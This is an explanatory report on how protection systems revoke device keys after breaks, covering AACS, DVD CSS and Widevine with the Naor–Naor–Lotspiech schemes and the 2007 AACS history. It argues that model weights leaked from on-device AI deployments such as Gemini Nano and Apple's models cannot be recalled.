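# Renewability, key revocation and the permanence of leaked model weights

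## What renewability means, and what is shipped when a model runs on a device

Renewability is the ability of a protection system to restore protection for future releases after someone has broken it. The idea comes from films and games, which companies sell in encrypted form for use on players, consoles and computers that their customers own. The designers of these systems assume that some customers will get past the encryption, so they plan for recovery. Each player, phone or program holds a secret device key that unlocks protected content. When the designers learn that an attacker has obtained a device key, they revoke it, which means they encrypt later releases so that the key can't unlock them. The attacker can still use the key to unlock earlier releases.

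Technology companies now ship artificial intelligence models to the same kinds of devices, and some encrypt the model file much as a studio encrypts a film. But an attacker gains something different by extraction, which means obtaining a usable copy of a model from a device that the vendor intended only to run it. The copy needs no key, and the vendor cannot recall it.

### Weights and on-device models

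A model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture is the arrangement of mathematical operations applied to an input, and the weights are the numbers, set during training, that those operations use. Anyone who has both can run the model. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) explain in *Breaking SafetyCore* that a model usually ships as a file that describes the operations and contains the weights, while a separate program, the inference engine, does the arithmetic. A few engines dominate, and most of them are open source, so someone who copies the file can often get the engine for free.

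An on-device model runs on the user's own phone or computer, or in their browser, and its weights are stored there. Vendors run models this way because the user's data stays on the device, the features work without a network connection, and the vendor pays for fewer servers.

The most widely noticed example is Gemini Nano, a small language model that Google ships with its Chrome browser. In spring 2026, users found a multi-gigabyte file called weights.bin on their computers, and some took it for a virus. Google replied that the file is Gemini Nano, that Chrome has offered it since 2024, and that it powers scam detection and functions that developers can call (Android Authority, *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy*, 2026). The model takes up about 4 GB once installed, but Chrome requires about 20 GB of free space before it starts the download (Android Authority, *Google reveals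 how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*, 2026).

Chrome estimates the speed of a computer's graphics processor and then chooses a larger or smaller variant of the model. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) gives 4 billion and 2 billion parameters as example sizes (parameters are, for practical purposes, the weights). Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* explains that installing a separate model of this size for each feature is impractical, so summarising and chatting use the same base model. Some features add a small supplementary set of weights. Websites can also use the model, and the browser shares a single copy among them.

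Google says its on-device software reaches hundreds of millions of devices across Chrome, Chromebooks and Pixel watches. Fewer computers may well hold a copy of Gemini Nano, since Chrome downloads the model only to machines that meet its hardware requirements. The figure for Android phones is firmer. *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026) reports that Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026. The next generation, Gemini Nano 4, reached its first phones that August, after the Pixel 11 launch covered in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* (Li, 2026).

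Google builds Gemini Nano 4 on Gemma 4, whose weights it releases under an open licence. Gemini Nano is therefore a weaker example of a secret worth guarding, though it is a good example of how vendors ship models. Copies of Gemini Nano already circulate, including a 1.78 GB file that the user oongaboongahacker posted as *Gemini-Nano / weights.bin* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Apple has not named any openly published model as the base for its own. The company's third generation of models, which arrived with iOS 27 in mid-September 2026, includes two that run on the device. Apple describes AFM 3 Core as a model with 3 billion parameters, all of which take part in every computation. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, of which it activates between 1 and 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. A phone's working memory could not hold the whole larger model, so Apple keeps all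 20 billion parameters in the device's flash storage and loads the portions each request needs.

The storage requirement grew accordingly. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models*, reported that it rose from 8 GB to as much as 14 GB on newer iPhones. If the full model fits within those 14 GB, each parameter takes up at most 5.6 bits on average, compared with 32 in the usual uncompressed format. Apple achieves this with quantization, which saves space by storing each weight at lower precision but does not keep the model secret.

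Apple lists the iPhone 17 Pro, the iPhone Air and later models among the devices that need the larger allowance, along with many recent iPads and Macs. Older supported devices need up to 8 GB. A member of Apple's staff told developers that the company had used the same on-device model on all devices until this generation. There are now two tiers, but a very large number of people still have the same weights on their devices, and a copy from one device is as good as a copy from any other with those weights.

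Apple's three larger models run on servers, and their weights never reach the customer. They fall outside the problem altogether.

### Why encrypting the file does not settle the matter

Encryption normally keeps a message from third parties, who lack the secret that the sender and recipient share. On a consumer device, the recipient is also the person from whom the vendor wants to keep the content. To run a model, the device must in practice decrypt the weights, so it must hold the key and, while the model runs, the decrypted weights themselves. Both are inside hardware that the owner can examine for as long as they like. Encryption therefore protects the file in transit and in storage, but not while the model is running.

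Vendors can make the key and the decrypted weights harder to reach. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined how often they had done so. The team collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all. The team then ran apps that did encrypt their models, looked for the decrypted models in memory, and recovered them from 66% of the apps it ran.

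These figures are six years old and concern small models for tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards, so they are weak evidence of how well Google or Apple protect their files today. Two features of the work are less dated. Sun and colleagues kept their tools simple to represent a knowledgeable but not especially skilled attacker, and they regarded their result as a lower bound. They also found that app makers often bought the same models from the same suppliers. In their tests, 18 distinct models served 347 apps, so extracting a model from one app exposed it in every app that used it.

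Guyomard and colleagues extracted the image classifier from SafetyCore, an Android service that detects nudity in pictures. They concluded in 2025 that encrypting a model does not stop someone with full control of the device from extracting it.

A model vendor has one advantage over a film studio. A film has to leave the player as picture and sound, which a pirate can record without obtaining a key. A device running a model outputs only the model's answers, and the weights never need to leave the chip in normal use, so an attacker who wants the weights themselves has to get inside the device.

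### Device key, content key and content

A vendor's options after a leak depend on which of three objects has leaked, but discussions of leaks often confuse them. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray discs, clearly separates the three. *Next-Gen DVD Encryption*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), described AACS when its specifications came out.

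For each disc title, the publisher generates a random content key, which the post calls the disc key, and encrypts the film with it. The publisher then locks the content key so that the device keys of approved players can unlock it, and puts the locked key on the disc beside the encrypted film. A player uses its device keys to unlock the content key, then uses the content key to decrypt the film. The result is plaintext, meaning content in directly usable form.

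A vendor can protect a model file in the same way, with the weights in the place of the film.

| Object | On a disc | With an on-device model | What the vendor can do after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | A secret in one player | A secret in one phone, computer or program | Exclude it from later releases and issue a new one |
| Content key | Opens one title | Opens one model file | Use a new key for the next title or file; the old key still opens the copies already out |
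| Content | The film | The weights | Nothing that affects the leaked copy |

A device key is replaceable because it is useful only for what it unlocks, and the publisher decides that anew with each release. A content key is less replaceable, because the publisher can choose a new one for the next release but cannot re-encrypt discs already sold. A model vendor could ship the same weights again under a new content key, but anyone who had kept the old file and the old key could still decrypt the weights.

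The content has no such substitute. Decrypted weights run on any computer with enough memory, without the device key or the content key, and replacing both keys does not change the copy. Weights therefore correspond to the film in the comparison rather than to the keys, even though, like a key, they are a long string of numbers that the vendor wants to keep secret.

A stolen device key is also useful for longer to a film pirate than to someone stealing a model. The pirate wants next month's releases, each encrypted under a new content key, and so needs a device key that keeps working. Someone who wants a particular model needs the device key to work only once, to decrypt that model. If the key then expires or the vendor revokes it, the attacker loses only access to later versions.

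### Revocation, class breaks and the DVD

Revocation depends on how many devices share a key, and the DVD is an example where that number is large. DVDs are protected by the Content Scramble System (CSS), which dates from 1996. *Digital Rights Management Systems* describes how the body that licensed DVD technology issued keys to approved players. Each player held a small set of these player keys, which correspond to the device keys in this report. Each disc carried a block of data that a player with a valid key could use to obtain the disc's own key.

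In principle, a publisher could have revoked a compromised CSS player key much as in AACS, by no longer supporting it on new discs. But CSS had only a few distinct player identities, each shared by a large number of players. Revoking a key would have disabled new films for every honest owner whose player used it, so CITP judged the blacklist essentially useless.

If *N* players divide evenly among *K* sets of keys, revoking one set shuts out *N*/*K* players. For example, if 100 million players shared 100 sets of keys, each revocation would shut out a million players to stop one attacker. AACS raised the number of possible identities to about two billion, so that each belongs to one device or at most a few. Revoking one therefore angers almost no customers.

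CSS had a second weakness that revocation could not have fixed. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (1999) showed that the cipher was weak enough for an attacker to decrypt discs without a player key from any hardware, which left no compromised key to revoke.

A class break is an attack that works on every device of a kind, so revoking one device does not help. It can happen even when each device has its own key. Suppose all players of a certain make share a flaw that exposes the device key. If the publisher revokes one player's key, the attacker can extract another from a different player. To stop this, the publisher would have to revoke the whole make, which brings back the problem DVDs had, or repair the flaw in every player already sold. The designers of AACS tried to limit the damage by keeping kinds of players separate. According to slides from an event of the Chaos Computer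 Club, a German hacker association, hardware players and computer programs use keys in different ways, and a class break of the hardware does not yield device keys that work with ordinary PC drives.

Renewability includes more than revocation. Revoking a compromised key is the easiest way to recover, and it works when the break affects only one device or a few. After a class break, the vendor has to change all devices of that kind, usually by updating their software, before the next release is safe again. Both methods protect only later releases. For example, a player on the AACS blacklist still plays every disc made before its key was listed.

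The CITP post therefore predicted that AACS would control who could manufacture players but would not stop people from sharing films. The licensing authority can revoke only the keys it knows about, so it cannot revoke the key of a pirate who builds a player and keeps it private. Each newly extracted key also opens all the discs that exist at the time. Even if the prediction is right, a studio still has something to protect, because the pirate does not yet have next year's film.

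Anyone who extracts a model from a device has the whole product. The same file may have gone out to hundreds of millions of devices, and it could have been extracted from any of them. The copy will give the same answers in ten years as it gives today. It is unclear how much a defence that relies on recovering after a breach can do once such a file has leaked.

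## How device keys are revoked

A Blu-ray player may never go online. If an attacker gets one player's device key and the publisher learns of it, the publisher can't send the other players a warning or a new key, so any change has to arrive on the next disc. That disc can't build on earlier ones, because a player may have read none of them. Cryptographers call such a device a stateless receiver. It works only from the secrets its manufacturer installed and the disc in the drive.

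Getting a key to the right players under these conditions is a problem in broadcast encryption, the study of how to send one message to a large audience so that only a chosen group can decrypt it. The players can't all share one key, because the publisher couldn't exclude one without excluding them all. Giving each player its own key would let the publisher encrypt the content key separately for each permitted player, but the encrypted copies could take up too much space. AACS has room for 2³¹ players (about 2.1 billion), and at 16 bytes per copy, copies for all of them would take up 34 GB, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc holds.

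### Covering everyone except the revoked devices

*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) described a practical compromise, later adopted by AACS, in which keys are assigned to groups of devices. Before any device ships, the licensing body defines a fixed collection of subsets of the devices and chooses a long-lived key for each. Every device belongs to many subsets and receives secrets from which it can derive the keys of those subsets and no others.

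For each release, the sender then does the following:

1. It chooses a fresh content key and encrypts the content with it.
2. It picks subsets that do not overlap and that together contain every device except the revoked ones.
3. It encrypts the content key once under the key of each chosen subset and puts the results in a header in front of the content.

Each permitted device belongs to exactly one of the chosen subsets, so it can decrypt the content key with a single operation. Revoked devices belong to none of the subsets and never held a key that the header uses, so an attacker who pools all their secrets still can't decrypt the content key. Permitted devices don't need their secrets updated.

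The method's efficiency depends on which subsets the licensing body chooses. For example, eight devices, numbered 1 to 8, can be arranged as the leaves of a binary tree. The lowest branches group them into the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, and the next level up groups them into two halves, 1–4 and 5–8.

In what Naor and colleagues call the complete-subtree method, the subsets are the branches of the tree: single devices, pairs, halves and the whole tree. Each device stores four keys, one for each level. If an attacker extracts the keys of device 3, the sender can no longer use any branch that contains that device. To reach the other seven devices, it has to encrypt the content key three times: once for device 4, once for the pair 1–2 and once for the half 5–8.

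The subset-difference method adds subsets that consist of a branch minus a smaller branch inside it. "All eight devices except device 3" is then a subset with its own key, so one encryption is enough to reach the other seven.

| Revoked devices | Complete-subtree method | Subset-difference method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | {1, 2}, {4}, {5–8} | {1–8 except 3} |
| 3 and 6 | {1, 2}, {4}, {5}, {7, 8} | {1–4 except 3}, {5–8 except 6} |
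| 1 and 3 | {2}, {4}, {5–8} | {2}, {4}, {5–8} |

The last row is a bad case for subset difference. Devices 1 and 3 are in neighbouring pairs, so any subset that contains both 2 and 4 also contains a revoked device.

The shorter header requires more storage on each device. Device 3 belongs to 17 subsets of the subset-difference kind, and in a tree with 2³¹ leaves a device would belong to about 8.6 billion. No player could store a separate key for each. In the full version of the paper, Naor, Naor and Lotspiech (2002) explain how a device can compute the keys from a few starting values, which they call labels.

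The licensing body picks a random label for the top of each branch. A one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, turns the label at any point into three outputs: labels for the left and right points directly below, and the key of the subset that leaves out everything from the current point down. Anyone with a label can therefore compute all the labels below it but none above it.

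Each device receives the labels of the points that hang just off its own path through the tree, so it can compute the key that excludes any other single device but not the key that excludes itself. In the tree of eight, device 3 gets the labels of 5–8, 1–2 and 4. It can use the label of 5–8 to compute the key for "all except 7", for example, but it can't compute the key for "all except 3" because the label it would need lies on its own path. Device 3 also stores two labels for the half 1–4, one for the pair 3–4 and one key for when nobody is revoked, which makes seven values instead of 17.

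With *N* devices, of which *r* are revoked, the general costs are these:

| | Complete-subtree method | Subset-difference method |
|---|---|---|
| Encryptions in the header, at most | *r* log₂(*N*/*r*) | 2*r* − 1 |
| Values stored in each device | log₂*N* + 1 | ½(log₂*N*)² + ½log₂*N* + 1 |
| Values stored when *N* = 2³¹ | 32 | 497 |
| Encryptions when *N* = 2³¹ and *r* = 10,000 | about 177,000 | 19,999 |
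| Size of those encryptions at 16 bytes each | about 2.8 MB | about 0.32 MB |

The subset-difference header grows with the number of revoked devices, not the total number of devices. Revoking *r* devices takes at most 2*r* − 1 encryptions, but usually fewer. When Naor and colleagues simulated revocations spread at random over the tree, the header needed about 1.25 encryptions per revoked device.

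"Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers" also compared subset difference with the method then in use for DVD-Audio discs, which reserved 3 MB for the header. In that space, the older method could revoke about 10,000 devices and subset difference about 250,000. Part of the gain comes from revoking whole branches. If the licensing body gives all of a manufacturer's players neighbouring places in the tree, it can exclude the entire make with a single revocation after a class break, though this also shuts out the honest people who own those players.

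### The Media Key Block

On a Blu-ray disc the header is called the Media Key Block. AACS LA, the body that licenses AACS, sets out its format in the *Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012). Each player's 31-bit device number fixes its place in the tree. Each entry in the block uses 5 bytes to identify a subset and 16 to hold the encrypted key. AACS LA puts the average at 1.28 entries per revocation, or about 27 bytes, so 10,000 revoked devices would take up roughly 0.27 MB.

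A player stores 253 device keys, about half the 497 values that the formula gives for a tree of this size. AACS LA does not explain the number, but it matches Naor and colleagues' suggestion to reduce storage by dropping the largest subsets. Cutting off the top nine levels would split the tree into 2⁹ = 512 separate trees of about four million devices each, and a player would need 1 + 2 + … + 22 = 253 device keys. The drawback is that the block would have to serve each of the 512 trees separately, even when nobody is revoked. Princeton CITP's *AACS*, a post from February 2007, supports this explanation by reporting that all the discs then on sale listed the same 512 keys. A reader derived 253 the same way in the post's comments.

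To use the block, a player looks for the entry whose subset contains its own device number. It derives the key for that entry, which AACS calls a processing key, and decrypts the entry to get a media key. The media key is the same for every permitted player, but it does not yet open the film. AACS LA's *Pre-recorded Video Book* (2012) describes the rest of the chain:

1. The player combines the media key with the disc's volume identifier, using a one-way function, to get a volume key. The volume identifier is stored on the disc in a form that consumer recorders cannot duplicate, so a bit-for-bit copy on a blank disc will not play.
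2. The player uses the volume key to decrypt the content key, which AACS calls a title key, and can then decrypt the film.

This chain lets the disc manufacturer choose the content keys and encrypt the films, while AACS LA independently decides which device keys to revoke and supplies the block. The longer chain also adds another secret that can leak. A leaked processing key does more damage than a leaked content key, because it helps to open every disc whose block contains the matching entry.

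If a player finds no entry that applies to it, it treats its keys as revoked by AACS LA. The manufacturer decides what happens next, and AACS LA suggests, as an example, a diagnostic code for a service technician. Some manufacturers renew their players' keys on a schedule, whether or not anyone has broken them, and AACS LA expects a player that has missed an update to be revoked. It asks manufacturers to make the update as seamless as possible. For their players, revocation works as a deadline for installing new software, which takes an honest user a few minutes.

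Computers have an additional mechanism because the disc drive and the player program are separate products. Each ordinary Media Key Block carries a signed list of revoked player programs. A licensed drive stores the newest list it has read and checks it before giving a program the volume identifier. Once someone inserts a recent disc, the drive refuses revoked programs even for older discs. This is an exception to the rule that revocation affects only later releases. However, it works only if the drive enforces the list, and it has no effect on films that someone has already decrypted.

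### Refusing a licence online

A streaming service is in contact with the device whenever someone starts a film, so it can decide then whether to give that device the content key. It doesn't have to encrypt the key for two billion devices in advance.

Widevine, Google's system for protecting streamed video, works this way. Google does not publish the protocol. Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022), in *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit*, reconstructed it by analysing four Android phones, and they cite an estimate that more than five billion devices have Widevine installed. On a phone, the chain of keys runs as follows:

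1. The manufacturer installs a small block of data that contains a device identifier and a 128-bit device key.
2. The phone uses keys derived from the device key to request a certificate. Google's provisioning server sends back an RSA key pair (a private key and a matching public key), which the phone encrypts and stores. It normally does this only once.
3. To play a title, the phone sends a licence request to the streaming service's licence server. The request describes the device and includes a random number, so that an attacker can't reuse an old reply. The phone signs it with its RSA private key.
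4. If the server approves, it returns a session key that only this phone's private key can decrypt. It also returns the content keys, encrypted under keys derived from the session key.
5. The Widevine module on the phone decrypts the content keys and then the video.

Each content key comes with conditions, such as how long the phone may use it. Patat and colleagues also compared the phone's messages with those of web browsers and found that the protocol works similarly in browsers. However, a browser has no factory-installed device key and relies on an RSA key hidden in the software.

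The server revokes a device by refusing its request at step 4. This requires no tree or header, and it applies to the whole catalogue, including films released years earlier. With a disc, however, the customer already has the locked content key.

The server can also adjust video quality to how securely a device handles keys and video. On Android, some Widevine devices handle both inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor meant to keep secrets even from the device's owner. Others do everything in ordinary software and receive video below high definition, so a service loses less when someone breaks one of them.

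A licence server needs a list of the devices it should refuse. Google publishes a status list for Widevine, which records the certificate of each device *model* as either fine or revoked, according to Axinom, a supplier of licensing software. By default, a server also rejects models that are not on the list. If its list is out of date, the server keeps serving models that attackers have since broken. Microsoft requires companies that run servers for PlayReady, its competing system, to update their revocation lists once a week.

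According to DoveRunner, another licensing supplier, Google revokes a device model or a version of the Widevine software when someone finds a vulnerability in it or when support ends. A list of models is much less precise than the AACS tree, which can single out one player in two billion. Revoking a model cuts off everyone who owns that phone, the same problem DVD player keys had.

Streaming services can sometimes allow revoked devices to keep playing video. The support page *ErrorCode 7110* explains that DoveRunner's servers block revoked devices by default, but that a service can override the block, for instance for the convenience of customers with certain Android devices. The decision to enforce a revocation can therefore rest with a company that loses viewers by enforcing it.

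### Finding out which key to revoke

Both forms of revocation work only against known keys, and the licensing body usually has to find out for itself which device attackers have broken. Cryptographers call this traitor tracing, where the traitor is the device whose keys have leaked. Jin and Lotspiech (2007) point out that the evidence depends on what the pirates release.

The simplest case is a pirate decoder, a box or program that contains device keys and plays protected discs. Its makers may have made it hard to take apart, so Naor and colleagues treat it as a black box. They feed it specially prepared messages and check whether it decrypts them.

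Suppose a decoder contains the keys of device 6 in the tree of eight. The investigator makes a header with the correct content key for devices 5–8 and random data in the entry for 1–4. The decoder works, so its keys come from 5–8. Next, the investigator puts the correct key only in the entry for 7–8, and the decoder fails, which leaves 5 and 6. A header that is correct only for device 5 also fails, so the traitor must be device 6. Three tests are enough for eight devices, and 31 would be enough for 2³¹. The subset-difference method splits the devices less evenly, with up to two thirds on one side, so the worst case for 2³¹ devices rises to about 53 tests.

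A more careful pirate combines keys from several devices and may build a decoder that works only some of the time. The tracing method still works in this case. Suppose the decoder succeeds with probability *p* on an ordinary header with *m* entries. The investigator replaces the entries with random data, one after another until none are left. The success rate falls from *p* to zero over these *m* steps, so at least one step must lower it by *p*/*m* or more. Unless the pirate has broken the encryption itself, the decoder must contain a key for the entry replaced at that step.

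The investigator splits that subset in two and repeats the test. Eventually the search either isolates a single device, which the licensing body revokes, or finds a header that every honest device can use but the decoder cannot. In the second case the licensing body never learns exactly whose keys leaked, but it can put the same arrangement of subsets on all future discs, which the decoder will be unable to decrypt.

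The method assumes that the investigator can reset the decoder after each test, so that it can't detect the testing and shut down. This is realistic for software, which the investigator can run in a simulator. For a header of *m* entries, the number of messages needed to measure small changes in the success rate grows roughly as *m*² log *m*. A header of 512 entries requires millions of messages, which is practical for software but much less so for a hardware decoder that takes discs.

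AACS LA expected pirates to respond by no longer distributing their decoder. They could keep a compromised player private and run a server that gives out only content keys or decrypted films. AACS LA noted that this would be more expensive and legally riskier for the pirates, but it would leave investigators with no decoder to test.

Sequence keys are meant to trace a pirated copy to the group of players it came from. AACS LA generates a matrix of keys with 256 columns and up to 65,536 rows, and each player gets one key from every column. A disc can carry a second block, the Sequence Key Block, from which different players compute different variants of the media key, up to 1,024 in all. The film also contains variations, and a player's media key variant determines which of them it decrypts and therefore which appear in a pirated copy.

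If 2³¹ players are divided evenly among 1,024 variants, one pirated film narrows the search to about two million players. If the players are divided again for each film, a second pirated film would narrow it to about 2,000, and a third to about two. A pirate who owns several players can slow the search by switching between them or mixing their output.

Thousands of players share each sequence key. If the rows are used evenly, about 33,000 players hold any given key, so AACS LA can't revoke a leaked key without also cutting off innocent players. The Sequence Key Block therefore offers several columns in turn. A player obtains its answer from the first column unless its key there has leaked, in which case it gets only a link to another column, where it tries again with a different key. If pirates have extracted 1% of the keys in every column, the expected number of innocent players still without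 an answer after five columns is 0.2 out of 2.1 billion. AACS LA can then end the block with a zero, which only the compromised players reach.

This scheme has a large but finite capacity, and by 2012 AACS LA had specified a replacement that builds the variants into the tree-based Media Key Block itself.

In the early years, AACS LA made little use of these mechanisms. CITP had seen no disc with sequence keys by February 2007, when an attacker published a processing key. Since all discs used the same 512 processing keys, AACS LA could learn from the leak only that the player was among 0.2% of possible players, and that one key could help decrypt every disc on the market. If AACS LA had varied the keys from disc to disc, the attacker would have had to extract and publish many of them, and each would have narrowed the search further. CITP could not explain why AACS LA had not done this. Some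 of its readers suggested that the production process was still immature, and others that tracing was pointless when everybody knew which two software players the attackers were using.

Tracing and revocation depend on each other. Jin argues in *A Closer Look at Broadcast Encryption and Traitor Tracing for Content Protection* that a revocation scheme without tracing can be insecure, and that tracing is insufficient if the authority can't revoke what it finds and then trace again. Repeated tracing matters because pirates can break another player after one is revoked.

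### The limit in the security definition

Naor and colleagues prove that their methods are secure if the underlying ciphers are. They define "secure" precisely, in terms of a game between an attacker and the sender.

The attacker chooses devices to compromise, one at a time, and receives all the secrets in each. Meanwhile, it may have the sender encrypt messages of its choice and may see how honest devices react to forged messages. It then names a message and a list of devices to revoke, which must include every device it has compromised. The sender encrypts either that message or a random one of the same length. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can tell which one the sender encrypted with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

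This guarantee holds however many devices the attacker has compromised and however they cooperate, but only if every compromised device is on the revocation list. If even one is missing, it can decrypt the message like any honest device. In the 2001 version, Naor and colleagues explain the condition: "otherwise it is not possible to protect the plaintext".

A sender can never be sure of meeting the condition, because it would have to know about every compromised device at the moment of release. Suppose that each of 100 million devices has a one in 100 million chance of being secretly compromised, independently of the others. The probability that none is compromised is about 37%. Tracing depends on evidence that pirates leave when they use a key, so it helps with the next release rather than the current one.

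Naor and colleagues point out that a revoked attacker can record encrypted messages and decrypt them later with a newly acquired valid key. They propose treating all unassigned device numbers as revoked, which prevents new devices from opening old messages and adds at most log₂*N* revocations to the header. This doesn't help if the attacker keeps an encrypted message and later, possibly years later, breaks a device that was valid when the message was sent.

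The definition does not cover plaintext that an attacker already has. The game ends when the attacker guesses which message the sender encrypted, and the sender has no move for taking a message back. Naor and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing the purpose of copyright protection as keeping pirates off the legal distribution channel so that they have to set up their own. Cable television pirates, for instance, would have to build their own cable network. Stopping such a channel requires other means, and for decrypted weights the channel can be an ordinary download site.

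## What revocation has achieved against real breaks

In May 2007, AACS LA first revoked device keys in response to a real break. The new discs excluded the leaked keys as intended, but a commercial program could copy those discs five days before they went on sale.

### AACS in 2007

In January 2007, attackers began publishing content keys for individual films on HD DVD, a rival to Blu-ray that AACS also protected. In late February, someone published a device key, which could decrypt any disc its player could play. The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May, about three months later.

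CITP Blog's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* explains that the licence agreement required AACS LA to give player manufacturers ninety days' notice before revoking their keys, so that they had time to update their products. This notice period accounts for nearly all of the three-month delay.

Some customers got the new discs a few days early and found that the leaked keys did not work on them. But on 17 May, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, updated its AnyDVD program to copy the new discs too. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked all the published ones.

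AACS LA could examine AnyDVD to work out which player SlySoft had broken, then revoke that player's key as well. But it would have to give the manufacturer another ninety days' notice, so AnyDVD would keep copying new discs until at least mid-August. According to CITP Blog, AACS LA might negotiate a shorter notice period, but pressing and shipping new discs would still take several weeks. An attacker could also extract keys from several players and release them one at a time.

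The revocation stopped people who relied on the published keys from using them on new discs, so they needed an up-to-date copying program instead. One reader of the blog concluded that AACS could at most ensure that every copying program would eventually need updating.

Revoking a key can also make things worse for the studios. Princeton CITP considered an attacker who keeps a player's device keys secret and publishes only the content keys of a few discs each week. If AACS LA identifies the player and revokes its keys, the attacker no longer has a reason to hide them and can publish them, which opens every disc released so far. If AACS LA does nothing, the attacker keeps leaking some titles, but the rest stay protected. The attacker can therefore publish content keys just slowly enough that revocation would hurt the studios more than the leaks do.

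How much this matters depends on what the older discs are still worth. A reader of the post objected that studios earn most of a title's revenue in the first days and weeks, so they would lose little by exposing old titles to protect new ones.

### The share of a title's value that a studio keeps

In early 2007, before the first revocation, the computer scientists Ed Felten and Alex Halderman modelled the contest over AACS in posts for Princeton CITP. They asked how much a studio keeps of what they called the marginal value of protection. This is the revenue the studio would earn if nobody could defeat AACS, minus the revenue it would earn if AACS had no effect.

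The marginal value of protection can be negative. For instance, Felten and Halderman could not play their own HD DVDs on their computers because the AACS rules did not accept their video cards, and customers with the same problem might stop buying discs. If the value is negative, a rational studio would release its films without AACS, so the model assumes that the value is positive.

The outcome depends on two quantities:

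- The commercial life, *L*, is the time constant with which a title's protection value declines after release. After *L* days, the title earns 37% as much per day as it did at first.
- The time to break, *C*, is the average number of days an attacker needs to compromise a new device. The chance of a new compromise is the same every day, however long ago the last one was.

When the attacker uses a compromised device, all existing titles lose whatever protection they had left. AACS LA immediately revokes the device, and the attacker has to find another to open later titles.

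The studio's share follows from a short integral. At age *t*, a title earns a fraction (1/*L*)e^(−*t*/*L*) of its total protection value per day. The probability that the attacker has not compromised a new device since the title's release is e^(−*t*/*C*). The title earns protection value only while no such break has happened, so the expected share is the product of the two, added up over all ages:

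∫₀^∞ (1/*L*) e^(−*t*/*L*) · e^(−*t*/*C*) d*t* = (1/*L*) / (1/*L* + 1/*C*) = *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If the attacker needs three weeks on average to break a new device and a title's commercial life is four months, or about 120 days, the studio keeps 21/(21 + 120), or 15%, of the protection value. If the attacker needs four months and the commercial life is three weeks, the studio keeps 85%. If the two periods are equal, it keeps half.

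Felten and Halderman had no good data on either quantity. They guessed that *C* would be a matter of weeks and *L* a matter of months, which would be bad for AACS. A reader suggested a commercial life of only two or three weeks, because no film in the top ten of DVD sales at the time had been on the chart for more than five weeks. With *C* at three weeks, this shorter *L* would raise the studio's share to between 50% and 60%.

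The integral assumes that the attacker uses every new key immediately. In the full model, the attacker does better by waiting for a while after the last revocation, because using a key reveals it and more new titles will be on sale by then. Felten and Halderman therefore give *C*/(*C* + *L*) as an approximation. At best, the attacker could space the breaks evenly, one every *C* days, which would reduce the studio's share from 15% to 8% in the first example and from 85% to 83% in the second.

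Several of the model's other assumptions are more favourable to the studio than reality was in 2007. AACS LA always identifies the device the attacker used and revokes it without delay, and an attacker who has broken one player is no quicker at breaking the next. On the other hand, the model assumes that all attackers work together and aim only to deprive the studio of revenue.

The formula also assumes that a break destroys all of a title's remaining protection value. Another reader objected that attackers had broken CSS, the protection on DVDs, long ago, so *C* was effectively zero, yet the studios clearly still valued it. The reader explained that many people won't bother with an unauthorised copy if playing one takes enough effort. If so, the studio keeps more value than the formula predicts, at least until someone makes copying easy.

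### Delays and class breaks

To add a delay to the model, suppose AACS LA needs *D* days to revoke a key after the attacker starts using it. Like SlySoft, the attacker uses one key at a time and keeps any others in reserve.

The attacker finds a key every *C* days on average, and each key works on new releases for *D* days. If *C* is greater than *D*, the attacker has a working key for a fraction *D*/*C* of the time, and titles released during that time earn no protection value. The other titles keep *C*/(*C* + *L*) on average, as before. The overall share is:

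(1 − *D*/*C*) × *C*/(*C* + *L*) = (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *L*)

If *C* is less than *D*, the attacker finds keys faster than AACS LA can revoke them. In the long run, the attacker always has another key in reserve, and the studio's share falls to zero.

| Time to break (*C*) | Commercial life (*L*) | Immediate revocation | Revocation after 3 weeks | Revocation after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 4 months | 15% | 0% | 0% |
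| 4 months | 3 weeks | 85% | 70% | 21% |

Even when devices are hard to break and titles lose their value quickly, the ninety-day notice period costs the studio three quarters of what it would otherwise keep, so it would gain a lot from a shorter one. But if attackers need only three weeks to break a device, reducing the notice period to three weeks makes no difference.

After a class break, the time to break falls to the time the attacker needs to get another device of the same kind and repeat the attack. If that takes one day and the commercial life is four months, the studio keeps less than 1% even if AACS LA revokes every device immediately. Once the manufacturer has fixed the flaw, *C* becomes the time attackers need to find a new one, and *D* becomes the time the manufacturer needs to replace everything with the old flaw.

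### Replacing Widevine in browsers

Google has regularly replaced whole classes of Widevine clients in desktop browsers. In a browser, Widevine's secrets are in a software component called the content decryption module. When Google fixes a security problem, it distributes a new module and later revokes all the earlier ones. Axinom's *DRM Announcements* gives these schedules:

| New module in the stable release of Chrome | Available to other browsers based on Chromium | Old modules revoked | Days from Chrome release to revocation |
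|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2022 | 15 November 2022 | 6 December 2022 | 42 |
| 14 August 2024 | 3 September 2024 | 31 October 2024 | 78 |
| 4 February 2025 | 19 February 2025 | 30 April 2025 | 85 |
| 28 October 2025 | 15 November 2025 | 20 January 2026 | 84 |

Other companies also use Chromium, the open-source browser code on which Google builds Chrome, and they got the new module two to three weeks after Chrome's users did. Most browsers update automatically, so few viewers would notice the change. Protected video could stop playing for those who hadn't updated by the revocation date.

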